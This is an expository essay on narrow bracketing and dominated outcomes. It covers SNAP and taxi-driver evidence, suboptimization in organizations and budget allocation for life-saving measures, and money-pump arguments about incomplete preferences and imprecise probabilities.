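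For each extra dollar in SNAP benefits, households spent 50 to 60 cents more on food, compared with at most 10 cents more for an extra dollar in cash. The gap remained among households that had already been spending more on food than they now received in benefits. *How Were Extra SNAP Benefits Spent?*, a summary from the Digital Government Hub, reports that recipients of emergency payments during the COVID-19 pandemic also spent about half of the extra benefits on food.

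For a $200 benefit, the difference between the two rates is at least $80 a month. The household gets more or better food for that money, so the $80 is not a loss. Depending on its tastes, the household might be happier with less food and more of something else, but the program's purpose is to help families eat better.

After households began to receive benefits, they also bought fewer store brands and used fewer coupons, mostly when buying food. Saving a dollar on food still left them a dollar to spend on something else, so they had as much reason to look for bargains on food as on soap. Hastings and Shapiro put the cost at only a few dollars a month. Even this outcome is not quite dominated, because looking for bargains takes effort and some people prefer the better-known brand.

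### Taxi drivers and daily targets

Taxi drivers can often decide when to go home, and some days pay better than others. If a driver treats each day as a separate decision and stops once she has earned a fixed amount, she works least on the days that pay best. Suppose she earns $40 an hour on a good day and $20 an hour on a bad one:

| Plan | Good day | Bad day | Total hours | Total earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
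| Stop after earning $200 | 5 hours | 10 hours | 15 | $400 |
| Work the same hours each day | 7.5 hours | 7.5 hours | 15 | $450 |
| Work longer on the good day | 10 hours | 5 hours | 15 | $500 |

If she cares only about total hours and total earnings, the daily target leaves her with a dominated total. She would earn $50 more by working the same hours every day, which doesn't require knowing in advance which days will be good. But a busy day may also be more tiring, in which case going home early could be the better choice.

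Economists disagree about how many taxi drivers work toward a daily income target. Camerer, Babcock, Loewenstein and Thaler started the dispute in 1997, when they found that New York drivers worked fewer hours on days with higher hourly earnings and concluded that the drivers had such targets. Henry Farber has challenged that conclusion several times. In *Is Tomorrow Another Day?*, he found that a driver's decision to stop work depended mainly on how long the driver had been working, not on how much the driver had earned. In *Reference-Dependent Preferences and Labor Supply*, his model allowed for a daily target, but he found that a driver's target would have to vary a great deal from day to day and that most shifts ended before the driver reached it.

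The early studies used limited samples of drivers' records. In *Why You Can't Find a Taxi in the Rain*, Farber (2014) repeated the 1997 analysis with every taxi trip in New York City from 2009 to 2013. Drivers tended to work more when they could earn more, whether or not they had expected the higher earnings. This is strong evidence that the typical driver does not go home after earning a fixed sum.

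There is evidence for a weaker version of the idea that drivers work toward a daily income target. Thakral and Tô (2021), in *Daily Labor Supply and Adaptive Reference Points*, looked at when during the shift drivers had earned their money. With a fixed daily target, $50 earned in the first hour should bring a driver as close to stopping as $50 earned in the last. They found that recent earnings made drivers much more likely to stop, while earlier earnings had a weaker effect. They explain this with a target that adjusts, after a delay, when earnings differ from what the driver expected. A driver who has a good morning comes to expect more from the day and keeps working, but she may still stop after a windfall late in the shift.

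Thakral and Tô argue that a moving target can reconcile the two sides, because drivers can respond to surprises as the 1997 study suggested and still work longer on days that are good throughout. A moving target also makes the loss in the table a poor guide to what real drivers lose, because that example assumes a fixed target.

Evidence from other places gives more support to income targets. *Taxi Drivers' Response to Cancellations and No-Shows* examined how drivers in Singapore responded when canceled bookings and missing passengers unexpectedly changed their income, and found responses consistent with income targets. In Kenya, Dupas and Robinson, in *Daily Needs Income Targets and Labor Supply*, found that many of 257 bicycle taxi drivers treated the cash they needed that day as a target. They suggest that this may be a personal rule against quitting early, since the work is exhausting.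 If so, comparing a driver's earnings with those of someone who works the same hours without a target could be misleading, because the driver might work less without the target.

### What field data can identify

The taxi dispute has lasted partly because researchers can see when drivers stop but not what they want or which days they consider together. A driver who goes home early on a good day may have a daily earnings target, or she may be planning her whole week and find busy days exhausting. An employee with a lot of company stock may have ignored the employer's match or may expect the company to prosper. Almost any record of choices could have come from a narrow bracketer with one set of tastes or a broad bracketer with another.

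Researchers can judge card repayments without knowing people's tastes, because one division of the money is cheapest for everyone. But the repayments do not show why people choose a worse one. Someone who brackets narrowly, deciding on each card separately and paying 10% of each bill, will match her payments to her balances. So will someone who considers both bills together but uses a bad rule, setting aside a single sum and dividing it in proportion to what she owes on each card. Gathergood and colleagues say that they would need random changes in people's balances to distinguish paying a fixed percentage from balance matching.

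The gasoline study also doesn't depend on knowing people's tastes, because it compares two changes that leave a household with the same options. Even so, Hastings and Shapiro could explain the result in several ways. They compared a model in which people dislike spending an unusual amount on gasoline with one based on loss aversion and one in which a price rise draws attention to price and away from quality. The first model, the only one that requires people to keep a separate budget for gasoline, fitted best, but the other two fitted almost perfectly once Hastings and Shapiro relaxed some of those models' assumptions.

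None of these studies estimates how many people bracket narrowly, so they cannot confirm the laboratory estimates. In the laboratory, Ellis and Freeman could give the same person the same budget again and change only the decision that accompanied it. The retirement plan study comes closest, but it compares different employees before and after the change. A stronger field test would follow individual employees whose company moved its match from one investment to another, and record whether they adjusted their own accounts to compensate.

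## Divided organizations and suboptimization

In a company or a government, different people make the separate decisions, and often nobody compares the possible totals, whereas a person who keeps savings while carrying card debt can see both balances. *Suboptimization* happens when each part of an organization does best by its own measure but makes the whole organization worse off. The organization then brackets narrowly even if every manager considers everything within her own department.

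### Why organizations divide their decisions

The economists Charles Hitch and Roland McKean studied this problem in the early 1950s at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. They used the word "suboptimization" more neutrally. In *Sub-Optimization Criteria and Operations Research*, McKean (1953) applies it to any choice that a level of management below the top makes from a narrow list of options, whether the choice turns out well or badly.

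McKean thought organizations have to accept suboptimization. Everything a firm might buy, from bookkeepers to overhead cranes, competes for the same money, and no top manager can compare all the uses at once. So she divides the budget among departments, which divide it again. McKean notes that one person may do the same when she fixes a budget for food and later chooses cuts of meat within it. Hitch and McKean (1960), in *The Economics of Defense in the Nuclear Age*, split their subject into three levels: how many resources the nation has, what share goes to national security, and how efficiently the defense departments use that share.

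When an organization must divide its decisions among units, the overall result depends heavily on how each unit measures success. Hitch (1953), in *Sub-Optimization in Operations Problems*, warns that calculating the best plan by the wrong criterion amounts to answering the wrong question. One of McKean's examples is a sales department that tries to maximize sales per dollar of selling expense. Suppose it can spend $1 million to sell $10 million of goods, or $2 million to sell $16 million. The first plan has the better ratio, 10 to 1 against 8 to 1. But if the goods cost half their price to make, the first plan earns the firm $4 million and the second earns $6 million. McKean therefore prefers gains minus costs to any ratio. He wants each unit to use the criterion that top executives would use if they examined its problem themselves.

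A sensible measure can still leave out effects on other departments. McKean describes a delivery department looking for the cheapest way to ship machine parts. If it buys trucks, the firm can advertise on their sides, but the firm's other goods may have to travel in smaller and costlier rail shipments. The department may also assume that using an idle truck costs nothing, even when another department could make good use of it.

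In *Fretting about Modest Risks Is a Mistake*, Rabin and Bazerman (2019) give an example in which one insurer covers the first $5 million of a claim and a second insurer covers the rest. The claimant offers to settle for $5 million. A jury might award anything from $1 million to $20 million, with an average of $6 million. The first insurer can't lose more than $5 million at trial and might lose less, so it refuses to settle. Together, the two insurers can then expect to pay $6 million instead of $5 million.

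### What the last dollar buys

Even if each agency spends its own money as well as possible, the government can still lose by giving too much to one agency and too little to another. Hitch used a "Golden Rule" for allocating scarce resources. Marshall proved the theorem behind it for a simple case in *A Mathematical Note on Sub-Optimization* (1953).

The reasoning is short. Two agencies share a budget B. The first receives x dollars and produces a benefit f(x), and the second receives the rest and produces g(B − x). The total benefit is

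f(x) + g(B − x).

Moving one more dollar to the first agency adds about f′(x) and takes away about g′(B − x), where the prime marks the benefit of one extra dollar. If the first number is larger, the move raises the total. If it is smaller, moving a dollar the other way does. No small move can help only when

f′(x) = g′(B − x).

The last dollar must therefore buy the same benefit in both agencies, or in every funded agency if there are more than two. A dollar may buy less in an agency that receives nothing, since that agency has no money to give up. This rule assumes that each additional dollar buys less than the one before. If a program achieves little until it reaches a certain size, an equal division may satisfy the rule and still be the worst one available.

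Suppose the last life that one agency saves costs $5 million, while another agency could save more lives for $0.5 million each. Moving $5 million from the first agency to the second would lose one life and save ten, if the second can save that many at that price. Alternatively, the government could take $5 million from the first agency, give the second $0.5 million, save as many lives as before and keep $4.5 million. If only lives and money matter, the original division of the budget is dominated. Neither agency can discover this from its own accounts, because each may have funded its cheapest measures first.

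Agencies can differ this much because they value the same benefit differently. Graham and Vaupel (1981) examined 35 studies of the costs and benefits of health, safety and environmental programs. Of the 24 that put a dollar value on a life, 15 used the earnings a person loses by dying. An agency that uses this method will stop spending at a different point from one that asks how much people would pay to reduce their risk of death.

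### American spending on saving lives

Tammy Tengs, John Graham and their colleagues tried to measure these differences for the whole United States. In *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (1995), they gathered published estimates for 587 measures, from medical screening to limits on toxic emissions. The median costs were:

| Type of measure | Median cost per year of life saved |
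|---|---|
| Medicine | $19,000 |
| Injury prevention | $48,000 |
| Toxin control | $2,800,000 |
| All measures | $42,000 |

In a second study, published in 1996, Tengs and Graham took the 185 measures that had national data and asked what the same money could achieve if it went to the cheapest measures first. Tengs gives the results in a report for the NCPA, an American think tank. The 185 measures cost $21.4 billion a year and saved about 592,000 years of life. The best use of that money would have saved 1,230,000 years, and Tengs puts the difference at about 60,000 lives a year.

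The waste in the existing pattern of spending shows up only when individual measures are compared, because the average cost of about $36,000 per year of life saved looks like good value. Controlling radioactive emissions at phosphorus plants cost $5.4 million per year of life. Screening black newborns for sickle cell anemia cost $236 per year of life, yet a fifth of them were not screened. Tengs calculates that moving $45,000 a year from the emission controls to the screening would add 192 years of life. To get the most from the full $21.4 billion, the country would have to fund every measure that cost less than about $600,000 per year of life, and none that cost more.

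*Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform*, by the legal scholar Heinzerling (2002), raises serious objections to these figures. Of the 185 measures, 90 were environmental, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had put only 11 of those into effect. Yet Tengs stated that the study assumed zero implementation for only 20 of the 185. The study must therefore have treated at least 59 of the other 79 environmental measures as if someone were following them, and it reallocated money that may never have been spent. Tengs replied that, according to experts she consulted, some of these controls might be in use without a rule. Heinzerling doubts that firms would adopt such expensive measures voluntarily when other people get most of the benefit.

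The data also include several estimates of the same measure, such as $2.3 million and $51 million per year of life for controlling arsenic at glass plants. Some of the apparent variation between measures is therefore disagreement between analysts. This disagreement probably can't explain all of the variation, because the two arsenic estimates differ by a factor of 22, while the medians for toxin control and medicine differ by a factor of almost 150.

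But the comparison is also biased against toxin control. Tengs and Graham counted only deaths, leaving out nonfatal illness and damage to ecosystems, and they discounted future benefits by 5% a year. At that rate, a year of life saved 30 years from now counts for less than a quarter of one saved today, which penalizes any measure that prevents cancer decades later. Anyone who cares about these other benefits could reject the cheapest-first plan, so the actual pattern of spending was not strictly dominated.

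Heinzerling shows that the research behind the figure of 60,000 lives does not support its famous use as evidence of bad regulation. More than half of the potential gain was in medicine, and less than 2% would have come from reallocating money within the EPA. Tengs's own calculation for 139 government regulations supports this, since reallocating the $4.11 billion they cost would save 117,000 more years of life annually, compared with more than 630,000 for the full set of measures.

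Heinzerling also reports the study's estimate that the country could have saved the same number of lives for $31.1 billion less a year. This saving can exceed the entire $21.4 billion spent because some measures, such as advising pregnant women to stop smoking, save more money than they cost.

But no official could have made most of these transfers. The costs include spending by firms and private citizens, and a regulator that drops an emissions rule does not receive the factory's savings to spend on screening babies. The figure of 60,000 lives is best read as a rough and probably inflated measure of how unevenly a whole country spends money on safety.

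### Projects that every manager refuses

Separate decisions about risk can add up badly even inside a single company, where the chief executive can move money. In the Outlook Business interview *Overconfidence Is Extremely Costly* (2017), the economist Richard Thaler recalls teaching executives from a publishing company, each of whom ran a magazine or newspaper. He asked whether they would make an investment with an even chance of gaining $2 million or losing $1 million. Only three of the 22 said yes, but the chief executive, who was also in the room, wanted all of them to invest.

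If the 22 projects are independent, they earn $11 million on average, and the company has about a 6.7% chance of losing money overall, which happens only if seven or fewer succeed. The three projects the managers would accept earn $1.5 million on average and have a 12.5% chance of an overall loss. By refusing the other 19, the managers give up an average of $9.5 million and make an overall loss more likely, although the largest possible loss is much smaller. The managers' combined choices are suboptimal but not dominated, like those of someone who turns down Samuelson's coin toss a hundred times in a row.

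Loss aversion, applied to one project at a time, could explain the refusals, but one manager told Thaler that he might get praise and perhaps a small bonus if the investment worked, and could lose his job if it failed. That manager may not be bracketing narrowly. Because he has only one project and one career, he could fully understand how the projects add up for the company and still be right, for his own purposes, to refuse.

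The two explanations call for different remedies. If managers fail to think about the total, the chief executive can show it to them or decide on all the projects together. If they fear blame, the company has to change how it treats people whose good gambles fail. Thaler's story can't show which matters more, because the chief executive differed from the managers in both respects. He was looking at 22 projects, and no single failure was likely to get him fired. A *Harvard Business Review* article that Low (2020) reposts also emphasizes blame, arguing that failure usually hurts the manager far more than the company.

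Blame can fall even on managers whose superiors approved the risk. In McKinsey Quarterly's *Debiasing the corporation*, Thaler describes chief executives who support a promising gamble but remember never having liked the idea when a competitor brings out a better product years later. He advises managers to write down the shared goals and assumptions before the decision is made, so that the company can later tell a bad decision from bad luck.

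Differences between units can be more harmful than shared caution because they can produce a dominated total. Rabin and Bazerman describe an executive with two meetings in one morning. In the first, she can choose a sure profit of $70 million or an even chance of $64 million or $78 million. She takes the gamble because it earns $1 million more on average. In the second, she turns down an even chance of gaining $10 million or losing $6 million. Together, her choices give the firm an even chance of $64 million or $78 million. The opposite choices would have given it an even chance of $64 million or $80 million.

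Two departments could easily make one of these choices each. Rabin and Bazerman observe that sales staff tend to seek risk to close a deal, while lawyers try to avoid it. Making one department more cautious to offset another's recklessness does not solve the problem, because the firm then pays to avoid risk in one place and takes it on without compensation in another.

They recommend that nearly every unit maximize expected profit. Separate decisions then fit together without discussion between departments, as they do for a risk-neutral person. They make exceptions for risks that could destroy the firm and for risks that move together. If all 22 publications depended on the same advertising market, for example, the company might face close to an even chance of losing $22 million. McKinsey's *What I learned from Daniel Kahneman* says that what matters is how much each project adds to the company's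 overall risk. An executive would have to assess this, since a manager who sees only her own project can't.

### How a price can coordinate two units

An organization can also charge its units for what they use. McKean reports that the US Navy sold clothing, printing and sea transport to military units instead of handing them out free, so that the users would take the cost into account. Each unit can see from a well-chosen price what the rest of the organization gives up when that unit takes another dollar, truck or hour of shared time.

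Suppose a clinics unit and a roads unit share a budget of $8 million for saving lives:

| Unit | Best projects | Other projects |
|---|---|---|
| Clinics | Up to $2 million, saving 6 lives per $1 million | Up to $6 million, saving 1 life per $1 million |
| Roads | Up to $4 million, saving 5 lives per $1 million | Up to $6 million, saving 3 lives per $1 million |

If each unit gets $4 million and spends it well, clinics save 14 lives and roads save 20, for a total of 34. Moving $2 million from clinics to roads would save two fewer lives in clinics and six more on roads, bringing the total to 38.

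A head office that knew every project could work this out directly. Dantzig and Wolfe (1960), in *Decomposition Principle for Linear Programs*, give a method that splits the calculation. A coordinating program sends each part a new objective, each part replies with the plan that best meets it, and the cycle repeats. In this example, it works as follows:

1. The head office begins by charging nothing. Clinics ask for $8 million to save 18 lives, and roads ask for $10 million to save 38. The office can fund any fraction of a plan, and the best it can do with $8 million is to fund 80% of the roads plan, which saves 30.4 lives. Another $1 million would save 3.8 more.
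2. The office therefore sets a price of 3.8 lives per $1 million. Each unit now looks for the plan with the most lives saved after subtracting 3.8 for every $1 million it requests. Both drop their weaker projects. Clinics ask for $2 million to save 12 lives, and roads ask for $4 million to save 20.
3. The office funds the new clinics plan and has $6 million left for roads. It combines two-thirds of the new roads plan with one-third of the old one, which costs exactly $6 million and saves 26 lives. The total is now 38. Another $1 million would save three more lives, so the price falls to 3.
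4. At this price, neither unit can offer a plan that improves the total, and the process stops.

The office has found the best division of the budget using only the cost and result of each plan, without a list of its projects. The final price also ensures that the equal-benefit rule holds, since every funded project saves at least three lives per $1 million and no unfunded project would save more than three.

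Even here, the price alone does not determine how much the roads unit should spend. At 3 lives per $1 million, the unit finds spending $4 million exactly as good as spending $10 million, so the office still has to tell it to spend $6 million.

### Where prices fail

The third step works only because the roads unit can carry out part of a plan. Many projects are all or nothing. Suppose three units share $10 million and each has one such project. The first costs $6 million and saves 30 lives, and the other two cost $5 million and save 24 lives each. The best choice is to fund the two smaller projects and save 48 lives, but no price leads to that choice. The first project saves 5 lives per $1 million and the others save 4.8, so at any price low enough for the smaller projects to pass, the larger one passes too, and the three together cost $16 million. At a price between 4.8 and 5, only the larger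 project passes, and the organization saves 30 lives with $4 million left over.

Economists usually avoid this difficulty by assuming *convexity*, which here means that an organization can carry out any mixture of two possible plans. In a work on industrial planning, Vietorisz quotes the economist Tjalling Koopmans, who wrote in 1957 that economists made this assumption mainly because of the state of their knowledge, not because it was realistic.

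Prices also mislead when the value of one unit's work depends on what another unit does. Suppose a faster ambulance service and a new trauma ward cost $1 million each. Either alone would save two lives, but both together would save 20. If the price is 3 lives per $1 million, each unit rejects its project, although the pair would save far more than the six lives charged. A price on money alone doesn't reflect how the projects affect each other, so someone has to evaluate them together.

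McKean thought internal prices would suit some military supplies better than others. Soldiers who buy their own clothing from an allowance have a reason to look after it, which is what the Defense Department wants. If they had to buy rifles and grenades from the same allowance, they might make choices that serve the department's aims poorly.

The method also relies on honest answers. Suppose the clinics unit wants a larger budget and reports that its weaker projects save 4 lives per $1 million, when they save only 1. These projects then appear better than the weaker roads projects, so the head office gives clinics an extra $2 million and raises the price to 4. Each unit ends up with $4 million, and the total falls from 38 lives to 34, the same as under the even split. By its own measure, the clinics unit has done better, saving 14 lives instead of 12. To catch the exaggeration, the head office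 would have to inspect individual projects, which the price was meant to make unnecessary.

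## Incomplete preferences and sequences of permissible choices

The head office that divided money between clinics and roads could compare them because it measured both in lives saved. Many choices have no such common measure. Someone deciding between two careers may think neither is better, yet not think them equally good. Her preferences are then *incomplete*, meaning they leave some pairs of options unranked. She can make a series of separate choices, never taking an option when she prefers another available one, and still end up with something she likes less than what she started with.

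### Unranked options and equally good ones

Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, gives the example of a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Suppose a woman prefers neither. To test whether she is indifferent, we can add a dollar to the egg. If she were indifferent, she would now prefer the egg with the dollar, just as she would prefer $11 to $10. If she still has no preference, the egg and the album are unranked. Taking a dollar away from the egg may not give her a preference either, though a large enough sum probably would.

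Such gaps can arise because options differ in several ways at once. In Lederman's *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023), a consumer who would gladly gain both an apple and an orange cannot rank some trades of one fruit for the other. Theorists often describe such a person with a set of utility functions, each with a different rate of exchange between the goods. She prefers one option to another only when every function ranks it higher. An extra dollar raises the egg's utility on every function, but some functions may still rank the egg above the album while others rank it below.

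*Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) lists more practical causes of incomplete preferences, such as unclear information about the options or too little time to work out which is better. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, would not count all such cases as incomplete. He treats a preference as a disposition to rank two options if one compared them, much as a calculator can add two numbers without having stored the answer. Someone who has never compared two apartments may therefore have complete preferences about them. The harder cases are those in which she has compared them and still has no ranking.

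A person who picks the album over the egg may have picked it arbitrarily, so her choice doesn't show that she ranks it at least as high as the egg. This is an objection to theorists who have defended the assumption that preferences are complete on the grounds that people do choose in the end.

### From A to B to A-minus

A is the egg, B is the album, and A-minus is the egg with a dollar less. She prefers A to A-minus but does not rank B against either. A choice is *permissible* if she does not prefer any other available option to it.

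She starts with A. Someone offers to swap it for B, and she may accept. Then someone offers to swap B for A-minus, and she may accept that too. She now has the egg but a dollar less than she started with, and she could have kept the dollar too by refusing the first swap. Thornley credits this sequence to the philosopher Ruth Chang.

Gustafsson's term for narrow bracketing is *myopic choice*. As in the 1981 problem, only someone who looks at both decisions together can see the loss. The combined outcome is dominated in the sense that fits incomplete preferences, because she strictly prefers another outcome that was available.

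Her loss can grow as she moves from the egg minus $1 to the album minus $1, and then to the egg minus $2. The two options in each decision differ in money by at most a dollar, so if a dollar is never enough to decide between them, she can lose $1,000 without ever facing a choice in which one option is better. An observer who took each choice as evidence of a preference would conclude that her preferences are circular. *A Rationalization of the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference* (2019) notes, citing the economist Michael Mandler, that preferences can lead to circular choices even when the preferences themselves are not circular.

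In the usual money pump, the victim's cyclic preferences give a reason to accept each trade, whereas this woman's preferences only permit her to accept. Gustafsson calls a money pump *forcing* if rationality requires the victim to go along with it at every step. The egg and album sequence is non-forcing, so a trader could not rely on it. She might keep the album, and the trader would only have swapped one object for another. The same kind of loss can occur without a trader. For example, a lawyer who resigns to join an orchestra and changes her mind before the first rehearsal may get her old job back at a lower salary.

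### Whether foresight helps

Suppose she knows from the start that both offers are coming. Her preferences permit either choice at the end, so she can't use them to predict which she will make. Without that prediction, she can't take the obvious precaution of working backward from her last choice to her first.

Gustafsson argues that she should refuse the first swap anyway:

1. If she makes both swaps, she pays for something that she could have kept for nothing, which is irrational.
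2. An irrational sequence must include an irrational choice, unless her beliefs or preferences are already irrational.
3. The second swap is not irrational. By then the original egg is out of reach, and the two remaining options are unranked.
4. The first swap must therefore be the irrational one.
5. Whether a choice is rational cannot depend on what she actually does later, so the first swap is irrational even if she goes on to keep the album.

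A shorter argument for the same advice is that accepting the album cannot bring her anything she prefers to the egg and may bring her something worse. Gustafsson turns this into a general rule, *precautionary backward induction*. It rules out an option that might lead to something worse than its alternative might, if the reverse is not true.

The advice seems too cautious for someone who knows how she settles such cases. If she always keeps what she has when she can't rank two options, she will keep the album, so the first swap looks harmless. Gustafsson replies that none of his premises concerns what she expects to do. To avoid his conclusion, she would have to say that her habit makes the second swap irrational, which contradicts step 3.

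Caution can itself cost her money. In Gustafsson's main example, adapted here to the egg and the album, she has the egg and knows that she will receive up to four offers. Each comes only if she has refused the one before:

1. Pay $1 and keep the egg.
2. Pay $2 and keep the egg.
3. Swap the egg for the album.
4. Swap the egg for the album and pay $1.

If she refuses all four offers, she keeps the egg for free. But suppose she works backward from the fourth offer, where she might take either the egg or the album minus $1, since they are unranked. Refusing the third offer could therefore leave her with the album minus $1, which is worse than the album, but not with anything better than the album. Out of caution, she would accept the third offer. The second offer is then in effect a choice between the egg minus $2 and the album, which are also unranked, so she might take either. Refusing the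 first offer could therefore leave her with the egg minus $2, which is worse than the egg minus $1, but not with anything better than the egg minus $1, so she accepts the first offer and pays the dollar.

This pump is forcing, at least for someone who follows the cautious rule. A person who considered each offer on its own would not pay the dollar, since she prefers the egg to the egg minus $1. She could still refuse the album at the third offer and then pay to get it at the fourth, which would leave her with another dominated outcome.

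Gustafsson concludes that rational preferences must be complete. The example alone does not establish this, and he sets out the other premises he needs:

- It is irrational to pay knowingly for something that one could have kept for nothing.
- If certain preferences force someone into irrationality in any possible situation, those preferences are irrational everywhere, however unlikely the situation is.
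- The example describes a possible situation.
- Unranked options stay unranked after some small loss to one of them, and if this holds for one option, it holds for the other.
- Whether a choice is rational depends only on what can still happen, so options that have gone do not matter.
- It does not depend on what the person in fact does later.
- An irrational sequence includes an irrational choice, unless the person's beliefs or preferences are at fault.
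- She reasons backward, trusting herself to be rational at any decision that she can reach by rational choices.

Much of the dispute concerns the premise about options that are no longer available and the premise about irrational sequences of choices. Both premises also matter in an argument about beliefs.

### Two bets on one claim

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues that no perfectly rational person has an *imprecise probability*, a range such as 10% to 80% instead of a single number. He uses an example to show why many philosophers think a reasonable person could have one. A stranger takes a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a smaller tube of toothpaste out of a bag, and you have to judge how likely the next object is to be toothpaste.

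His argument uses two bets on the same claim. The first loses $10 if the claim is true and wins $15 if it is false. The second wins $15 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false. The person offered them cares only about money and is risk neutral. She knows that she will be offered both bets, one right after the other, and that her opinion of the claim will not change in between.

| Choice | Claim true | Claim false | Average at 10% | Average at 80% |
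|---|---|---|---|---|
| First bet only | −$10 | +$15 | +$12.50 | −$5 |
| Second bet only | +$15 | −$10 | −$7.50 | +$10 |
| Both bets | +$5 | +$5 | +$5 | +$5 |
| Neither bet | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

If she has an exact probability p, the first bet is worth 15 − 25p dollars on average and the second is worth 25p − 10. These values always add up to $5, so at least one of the bets is worth taking. She takes the first if p is below 60% and the second if p is above 40%.

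If her probability ranges from 10% to 80%, each bet looks good at one end of the range and bad at the other, so she doesn't rank it against doing nothing. If that permits her to refuse each bet, she might end up with nothing when she could have had a sure $5. Risk neutrality protects a narrow bracketer from this kind of loss only if her probabilities are exact.

Elga insists only that she take at least one of the bets, not both, since someone nearly sure of the claim would do better with the second alone. Some theorists disagree, and Elga reports that the philosopher Isaac Levi saw no obligation to rely on the same probability in both decisions. Elga finds it absurd to refuse both bets but admits that he has no further argument for this.

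She could avoid the loss by always using the middle of her range. At 45%, the first bet is worth $3.75 and the second $1.25, so she takes both. But then a ticket that pays $100 if the claim is true would have to be worth exactly $45 to her. Someone who thinks the evidence is too weak to support an exact probability has as much reason to reject an exact price.

Gustafsson's cautious rule offers a way out that Elga does not discuss. If the agent refuses the first bet, she may end up with no bets, which is worse than having both. If she accepts it, she will have either that bet alone or both, and she ranks neither of these below anything she could get by refusing. She should therefore accept whichever bet is offered first, and can then decide freely about the second. The rule depends only on what she can still get, so she does not need to remember anything. However, the same rule costs her a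 dollar when she faces the four offers for the egg.

### A rule about options already turned down

Thornley proposes a policy of never choosing anything one likes less than an option one has already turned down. An agent who follows it may still swap the egg for the album, but she will not then swap the album for the egg minus a dollar.

The policy also protects her against the four offers. If she refuses the album at the third offer, she will not accept the album minus $1 at the fourth, so she knows that refusing the third leaves her with the egg. If she refuses to pay $1 for the egg, she will not pay $2. She will therefore end up with the egg or the album at no charge if she refuses the first offer, so she has no reason to pay.

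Thornley argues that the policy never makes her act against her preferences if her strict preferences are transitive, she knows what offers are coming and she reasons backward. Suppose she turns down X to reach a choice between Y and Z. With foresight, she would do this only if at least one of them was not worse than X. The policy could make her act against her preferences only if it ruled out Y as worse than X and left her with Z, which she likes less than Y. But then Z would also be worse than X, so she would not have turned down X.

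Elga had already considered some similar policies. In one, a person who refuses the first bet forms a plan to accept the second and carries it out. In another, she judges whole sequences of choices, so each refusal may be permissible even though refusing both is not. Elga adapts this second policy from a proposal by the philosopher Caspar Hare and from the principle "Caprice", which Weatherson defends in *Decision making with imprecise probabilities*. One way to apply it is to allow any sequence that is best at some single probability within her range. Accepting only the first bet is best between 10% and 40%, accepting both is best between 40% and 60%, and accepting only the second is best between 60% and 80%, while refusing both is never best.

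Thornley's policy covers options of any kind, but it depends only on what she has already turned down. Suppose she can keep the egg now, or give it up for a later choice between the album and the egg plus $1. If she keeps the egg, she misses the chance to get the egg plus $1, but she hasn't yet turned anything down, so the policy doesn't prevent this. To catch the mistake, she has to compare complete plans before she starts.

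*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023) combines the two ideas in a rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality. At each decision, the agent first discards every plan she likes less than another available plan, along with any plan she finds exactly as good as a discarded one. She may then follow any remaining plan that was not worse, at an earlier decision, than another acceptable plan. In the last example, she gives up the egg and may finish with either the album or the egg plus $1.

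Petersen proves that a person who follows this rule never ends up with an outcome that she likes less than another she could have reached. Her preferences may be incomplete and need not be transitive, as long as no chain of preferences leads from an option back to itself with a strict preference along the way. The result also covers plans that involve chance. If she picks an acceptable plan at each step, the result requires that the probability of an event not depend on what she plans to do afterward. It does not require this if she reasons backward. But she still needs the part of the rule that refers to earlier decisions, because backward reasoning without it can lead to a dominated outcome.

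Gustafsson's argument therefore shows only that incomplete preferences lead to losses for someone who ignores the options she has given up. These rules are inconsistent with the premise that she should ignore those options.

### What depending on the past costs

Elga's objection concerns Sally, who cares only about money and has an imprecise probability of rain. He compares her choice about the second bet when she has refused the first with the same choice when she was never offered the first. Her beliefs about rain and the monetary consequences of accepting or refusing are the same in both cases. Yet a rule that depends on past choices forbids her to refuse the second bet if she refused the first, but allows her to refuse it if she was never offered the first. Elga thinks rationality cannot demand different things of her when the two choices are alike in every respect she cares about. If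 she doesn't mind breaking a plan, he sees no more reason for a rule against breaking plans than for one against breaking mirrors.

He also rejects the idea that her opinion changes when she acts. On that view, refusing the first bet would narrow her range from 10–80% to 60–80%, and she would then want the second bet. By the same reasoning, someone who put on a rain poncho would have to become more confident of rain, although wearing it is no evidence of rain.

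The case of Sally is a strong objection to a *requirement* of rationality that depends on the past, but a weaker one to Thornley's policy, which is meant to describe what a capable agent might do. When Sally can't rank two options, she has to choose somehow. She could toss a coin, but a policy of remembering what she turned down has no downside for her and protects her from losses. However, the policy can't give her a reason, when she faces the second bet, that someone without her history would lack. Defenders of resolute choice would say that having adopted the policy is reason enough.

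Those who judge whole sequences can fault Sally's two refusals together without saying that either was wrong. Gustafsson finds this hard to make sense of, because people cannot choose a sequence all at once. If Sally did nothing irrational at any moment, the verdict on the sequence could never have guided her. In ordinary life, permissible steps do sometimes seem to add up to something impermissible. For example, a patient may skip any one of ten physiotherapy sessions, but not all ten. Her case differs from Sally's because missing the earlier sessions makes the tenth more important to her recovery, whereas Sally's first refusal did not change what the second bet would pay her.

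A different reply denies that each refusal is clearly permissible. Rinard (2015), in *A Decision Theory for Imprecise Probabilities*, treats a range of probabilities the way some philosophers treat a vague word like "bald". On their view, a statement containing the word is definitely true only if it is true on every way of making the word precise. Refusing the first bet is right at some probabilities in the range and wrong at others, so it is indeterminate whether Sally may refuse it. Refusing both bets is wrong at every probability in the range, so she definitely may not refuse both. This gives the verdict Elga wants without requiring exact probabilities, but it gives Sally little help with either bet on its own.

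Gustafsson's *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* (2016) draws a similar distinction for preferences. Someone who can't rank a career as a clarinettist against one in law may have no preference between them, or it may be indeterminate what her preference is.

### Whether the rule completes her preferences

If she swaps the egg for the album and then refuses the egg minus a dollar, she behaves like someone who preferred the album all along. In the online discussion of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, one critic argues that this is all Petersen's rule achieves, since the chooser picks a plan at the start and then acts as though her preferences were complete.

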